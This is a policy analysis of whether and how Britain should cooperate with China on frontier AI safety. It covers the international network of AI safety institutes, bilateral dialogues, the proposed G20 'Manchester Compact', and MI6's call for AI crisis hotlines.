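Adan, Guest and Araujo made the most detailed case for including China in the network. They argued that no country is immune to AI-enabled cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and that leaving out a country close to the frontier makes common safety standards less likely. They proposed three tiers. Core members would vote and see everything the network shares. Associate members, which could include China, would join working groups and see selected material. If existing members objected to China becoming an associate, individual Chinese scientists or institutions could join the third tier as observers. They also suggested trying out newcomers in fixed-term working groups, so that a failed collaboration would end with the project.

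Including China in the network would pose difficulties. Companies might give an institute less access to their models if they knew that it would share the results more widely. Some results bear on national security, and some methods are suitable for sharing only among governments that already share intelligence. A smaller group can discuss these more freely, and a larger one may end up doing only what its most cautious member will accept.

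The secrecy argument is stronger for some work than for other work. A Chinese observer in the fraud part of the 2025 exercise would have learned little that the participants did not later publish. Members have also begun to define what to withhold. In a paper for the 2026 meeting, Canada's institute recommended that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold ways of defeating a model's safeguards and details of chemical, biological and cyber tests. A rule like that would make observer status workable, but it would also keep China out of the subjects on which Britain has most reason to want its cooperation.

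The American position is a harder obstacle. The US has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and Singer and colleagues see little willingness in Washington to deal with CnAISDA. The US also missed the 2025 exercise, so its commitment to the Network already looks uncertain. Most of the leading developers are American, so Britain would be taking a serious risk if it sponsored China's entry and the US left as a result. A narrow project, such as agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, would be a much safer start. Adan, Guest and Araujo list such definitions among the information institutes can share at very low risk.

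China may be losing interest in a junior place in the Network. It has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which grew from 29 members to 38 by August 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported that in October the foreign ministry invited more countries to join. Participants in the GovAI discussion had warned in 2023 that Beijing would become less open to rules written without it. The new organisation's growth is consistent with that warning, although China might well have founded it even if it had a seat in the Network.

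## Direct talks between London and Beijing, and the plan for the G20

Because China was not in the Network, British ministers who wanted to discuss AI risks with Beijing had to rely mainly on ordinary diplomacy. Labour set out to revive that diplomacy after winning the July 2024 election. David Lammy, the Foreign Secretary, visited Beijing and Shanghai that October, while the government was auditing its relationship with China.

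### From Lammy's visit to Starmer's

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who later co-wrote the study of CnAISDA, wanted Lammy to use the visit to raise AI safety. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), he argued that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests coincided. Neither government wants an AI model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or a powerful system to deceive its developers, whichever country built it. He also pointed to signs that Chinese leaders took such risks seriously. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control, and a major Communist Party policy document that year had linked AI safety to national security.

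Singer suggested three areas of joint work, which he took from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

- emergency preparedness, including a way to convene the two countries' safety authorities;
- a framework to stop developers going ahead with models that reach certain levels of risk;
- funding for independent research on how to verify developers' safety claims.

He also argued that Britain should not try to cooperate with China on rules for AI-generated content, because Chinese law requires such content to reflect socialist values. He said Britain should screen technical exchanges in case they improved China's capabilities.

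Singer's evidence about China is mostly official statements, which are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. But emergency preparedness doesn't depend much on Chinese sincerity. Two governments can agree whom to call in a crisis without trusting each other's motives, and they lose little if they never use the arrangement. The proposals on risky models and verification would need far more trust, because each side would have to let outsiders check what its developers were doing.

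Keir Starmer visited Beijing as Prime Minister in January 2026. Reuters' *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026) credits the trip with helping to warm relations, and attributes the improvement partly to both countries' wish to diversify their trade amid friction with Washington. The results it mentions are visa-free travel for Britons and halved Chinese tariffs on whisky. It lists no results on AI, but officials held formal talks on the subject four months after the visit.

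### The UK–China AI dialogue of May 2026

The UK and China held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May. MLex's summary of the Chinese official statement, *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), lists the participants.

| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chair | Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control | Chris Jones, director of Technology and Analysis at the Foreign Office |
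| Also present | The National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) | The science department, the Cabinet Office, the Department for Business and Trade and the embassy in Beijing |

The two sides discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and their policies on it. They supported more practical cooperation and agreed to stay in touch about global AI governance. The summary mentions no hotline, joint test, incident reporting or date for another meeting.

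The choice of Sun as co-chair may suggest that the Chinese foreign ministry sees frontier AI partly as a problem of international security, on which rival states might negotiate restraints. This is weak evidence, since the choice may only reflect how the ministry divides its work. The agenda also seems broader than security, since several of the other participants deal with industry or trade, and MLex describes the subject as both the governance and the development of AI.

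The dialogue's participants are more encouraging than its results. Working with China on AI safety is difficult partly because no single Chinese body is clearly in charge of frontier risks, and at the dialogue British officials met five that have a say. But neither country's list of participants includes a defence ministry or an intelligence agency, which would probably know most about a serious cyber-attack caused by an AI system.

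This account comes from Beijing and may make the meeting sound more harmonious than it was. The two governments' summaries of a later conversation differed. On 8 September, Xi Jinping spoke by telephone to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July. According to Reuters, Xi emphasised common interests, called both countries "major technology powers" and suggested cooperating on technology, education, healthcare and finance. Downing Street also mentioned pragmatic cooperation, but said Burnham had also raised domestic security, the war in Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. Neither summary, as reported by Reuters, mentions the risks of AI.

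### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham set out his approach to AI two weeks later in his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Stan (2026) reports in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* that he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure.

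These aims are compatible, but they make it harder for Britain to present itself as a go-between. Burnham gave no details of the partnership and, as far as Stan reports, did not say which attackers it was meant to stop. Chinese officials could reasonably assume that China was one of them. Washington was also a difficult partner for the G20 plan. Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the US rejected any global scheme to control AI.

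The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains the urgency by his fear that AI systems could soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. It sets out four guardrails:

1. AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when something is going wrong and intervene.
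2. Developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention China. The company leaders Burnham had consulted or planned to consult came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He offered AISI's expertise "to other countries", without naming them, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

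China is a G20 member, so Britain doesn't have to decide, as Sunak did in 2023, whether to invite it or which sessions it may attend. But the G20 works by consensus, so China, Russia or the United States could block or weaken a text. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it was too vague, so it now has to write a more precise text that all three can accept.

For China, the fourth guardrail will probably be the hardest. A developer cannot keep an open-weight model away from bad actors, and Beijing has encouraged open release. In July Xi called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then spoke of the need to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these aims. A compromise might therefore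 be possible if the Compact left most open-weight models alone and restricted only those above some level of dangerous capability. Britain would then need agreement on that level and on who measures it, an issue the third guardrail also raises.

Beijing's attitude to the Compact is unclear. Xi told Burnham in September that the two countries should coordinate more through multilateral frameworks, which could include the G20. In November, however, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that new international rules on the cyber risks of AI should be made under the United Nations. China may prefer the UN because it gives developing countries more of a voice, which Chinese diplomats have wanted since Bletchley. It may also object to negotiating from standards drafted by AISI, a British security body.

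### Why the head of MI6 wants to talk to China

The most direct British appeal to Beijing came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December. She said that the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing AI's opportunities and risks, and that the two sides "can and must talk", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*. She accepted that some disputes would remain, but thought the two sides could still cooperate on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation" (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI 'Crisis Hotlines' With China*).

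She singled out China partly for its size and technical strength. More specifically, according to *英军情六处掌门人：事关AI未来，中国有重要话语权* ["Head of Britain's MI6: China has an important say in the future of AI"] (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, she said that Chinese institutions were at the forefront of developing open-weight models and were helping AI to spread across regions and industries.

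That matters because, as the MI6 chief said, "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*). She concluded, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (Associated Press, 2026, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*). Britain therefore has an interest in how Chinese companies test their models before releasing them.

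This is a better argument than the one ministers gave in 2023, which was mainly that China was a leading AI power, because it identifies a way decisions in China could harm people in Britain and a moment when someone could prevent it. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) makes the related point that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

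But it mainly supports testing before release, which Metreweli urged on developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's words. It gives less support to a hotline. If criminals downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it against a British government department, the developer would have no record of their use of it, because the model would be running on the criminals' own computers. Beijing might know nothing about the attack until London called, and could not switch the model off.

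The case for a hotline comes from another part of *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026). Metreweli warns that hostile acts short of war have no established rules, so governments can struggle to know when and how to respond. That raises the risk of misunderstanding and escalation, and she thinks autonomous tools could increase that risk. She also says she has felt the value of "quiet channels" with adversaries, who are often as worried as Britain about how fast the world is changing. She does not name China in that passage, but her reasoning applies there too. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a British network by accident, a quick call might stop London from treating it as a deliberate attack.

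Metreweli announced no agreement. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that there was no timetable for a hotline and that she still described China as a security challenge. Guancha reported her proposals and the G20 plan without criticism, which suggests that they don't offend a Chinese audience, but its report was not a response from the Chinese government.

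### Warning about China while asking for a hotline

A month before the speech, another British agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had angered Beijing. The NCSC had judged that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028 and called it the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK", according to *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). The article, in the state-run Global Times, reports on a question at a foreign ministry briefing on 4 November.

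Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity and using it as a pretext to suppress China's AI development. She said this would reduce mutual trust and "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance". According to Global Times, she also called the cyber risks of AI a common challenge for all countries. Global Times did not report any threat from her to end the talks with Britain.

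A government can warn about a state and still want a hotline to it. Governments need hotlines mainly with states they distrust, since they can already call friendly ones. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, when each had nuclear weapons aimed at the other. The US and China took a similar step at a summit in September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed there on a channel for AI incidents and on speeding up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

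The NCSC's warning strengthens the case for a hotline in one respect. If Chinese state hackers use AI more often, British officials will face more attacks whose origin and purpose are unclear, and will have more need of a way to ask Beijing about them.

A hotline would have practical problems, though. A Chinese official who called to say that an attack was an accident might be telling the truth or covering for an intelligence operation, and British officials would have to judge which. Their questions would also reveal information, such as what Britain had detected and how quickly. And if Britain reported a newly discovered weakness in widely used software, Chinese hackers might exploit it before anyone had fixed it. A hotline would be most useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists, where neither government has much to hide, and least useful for the state hacking that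 worries the NCSC.

The political problem is harder to solve. Mao linked Britain's security warnings to its standing on AI safety, and Beijing could likewise leave a hotline unanswered whenever London published an unwelcome assessment. Bill Drexel warned in 2023 that China tends to put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared concerns. Britain could reduce the risk by getting China to agree in advance to keep the channel open during disputes, but it could not enforce the agreement. Ending the published warnings would be a mistake, because British companies and public bodies need them to defend themselves, and a channel that depended on British silence would probably fail in the first serious crisis.

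### What a British channel would add

China has already agreed to an arrangement of this kind with the United States. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US kept chip export controls out of the discussion. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to create a channel.

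ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the agreement and says the next round of a broader AI dialogue would take place in November.

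There has been little visible progress since then. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, but Pearl writes that disputes over chips probably overshadowed AI and that it is unclear whether the meeting achieved anything substantial.

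If the American channel works, a British one would add less than Metreweli's speech implies. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the most serious incidents inside AI companies are likely to involve one of those two countries. Washington could pass Chinese warnings on to London. Britain also has few failures of its own to report, so Beijing has little reason to share embarrassing ones with it.

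Britain still has reasons to want a direct line. Washington might pass on a warning late or leave out details it considered sensitive, and an attack on British infrastructure might not interest it enough to use its own channel. A separate line could also still work if a quarrel over chips or tariffs closed the American one. Britain also has something to trade, because AISI tests frontier models and might discover a dangerous flaw before the developer does. But according to Constantin, Metreweli herself said that AISI receives only 0.004% of global AI spending, so there is a limit to what it can find.

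Regular meetings may be more useful than the line itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. London needs the same habit with Beijing. An official who receives an alarming message will find it easier to interpret if they know the sender and the two sides have already agreed what counts as an incident. The May dialogue could become that habit if the two governments repeat it and include the people who would handle a real emergency.

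Britain could also use the G20 to settle questions that the Americans and Chinese have not publicly answered, such as how serious an incident must be before a government reports it, how quickly it must do so and what it should disclose. The second guardrail already calls for developers to report incidents quickly, but it does not specify whether a government that learns of an incident should tell other governments. Adding that duty to the Manchester Compact would extend it to countries that have no hotline with Beijing or Washington. China could accept the duty without opening its laboratories to foreign testers.
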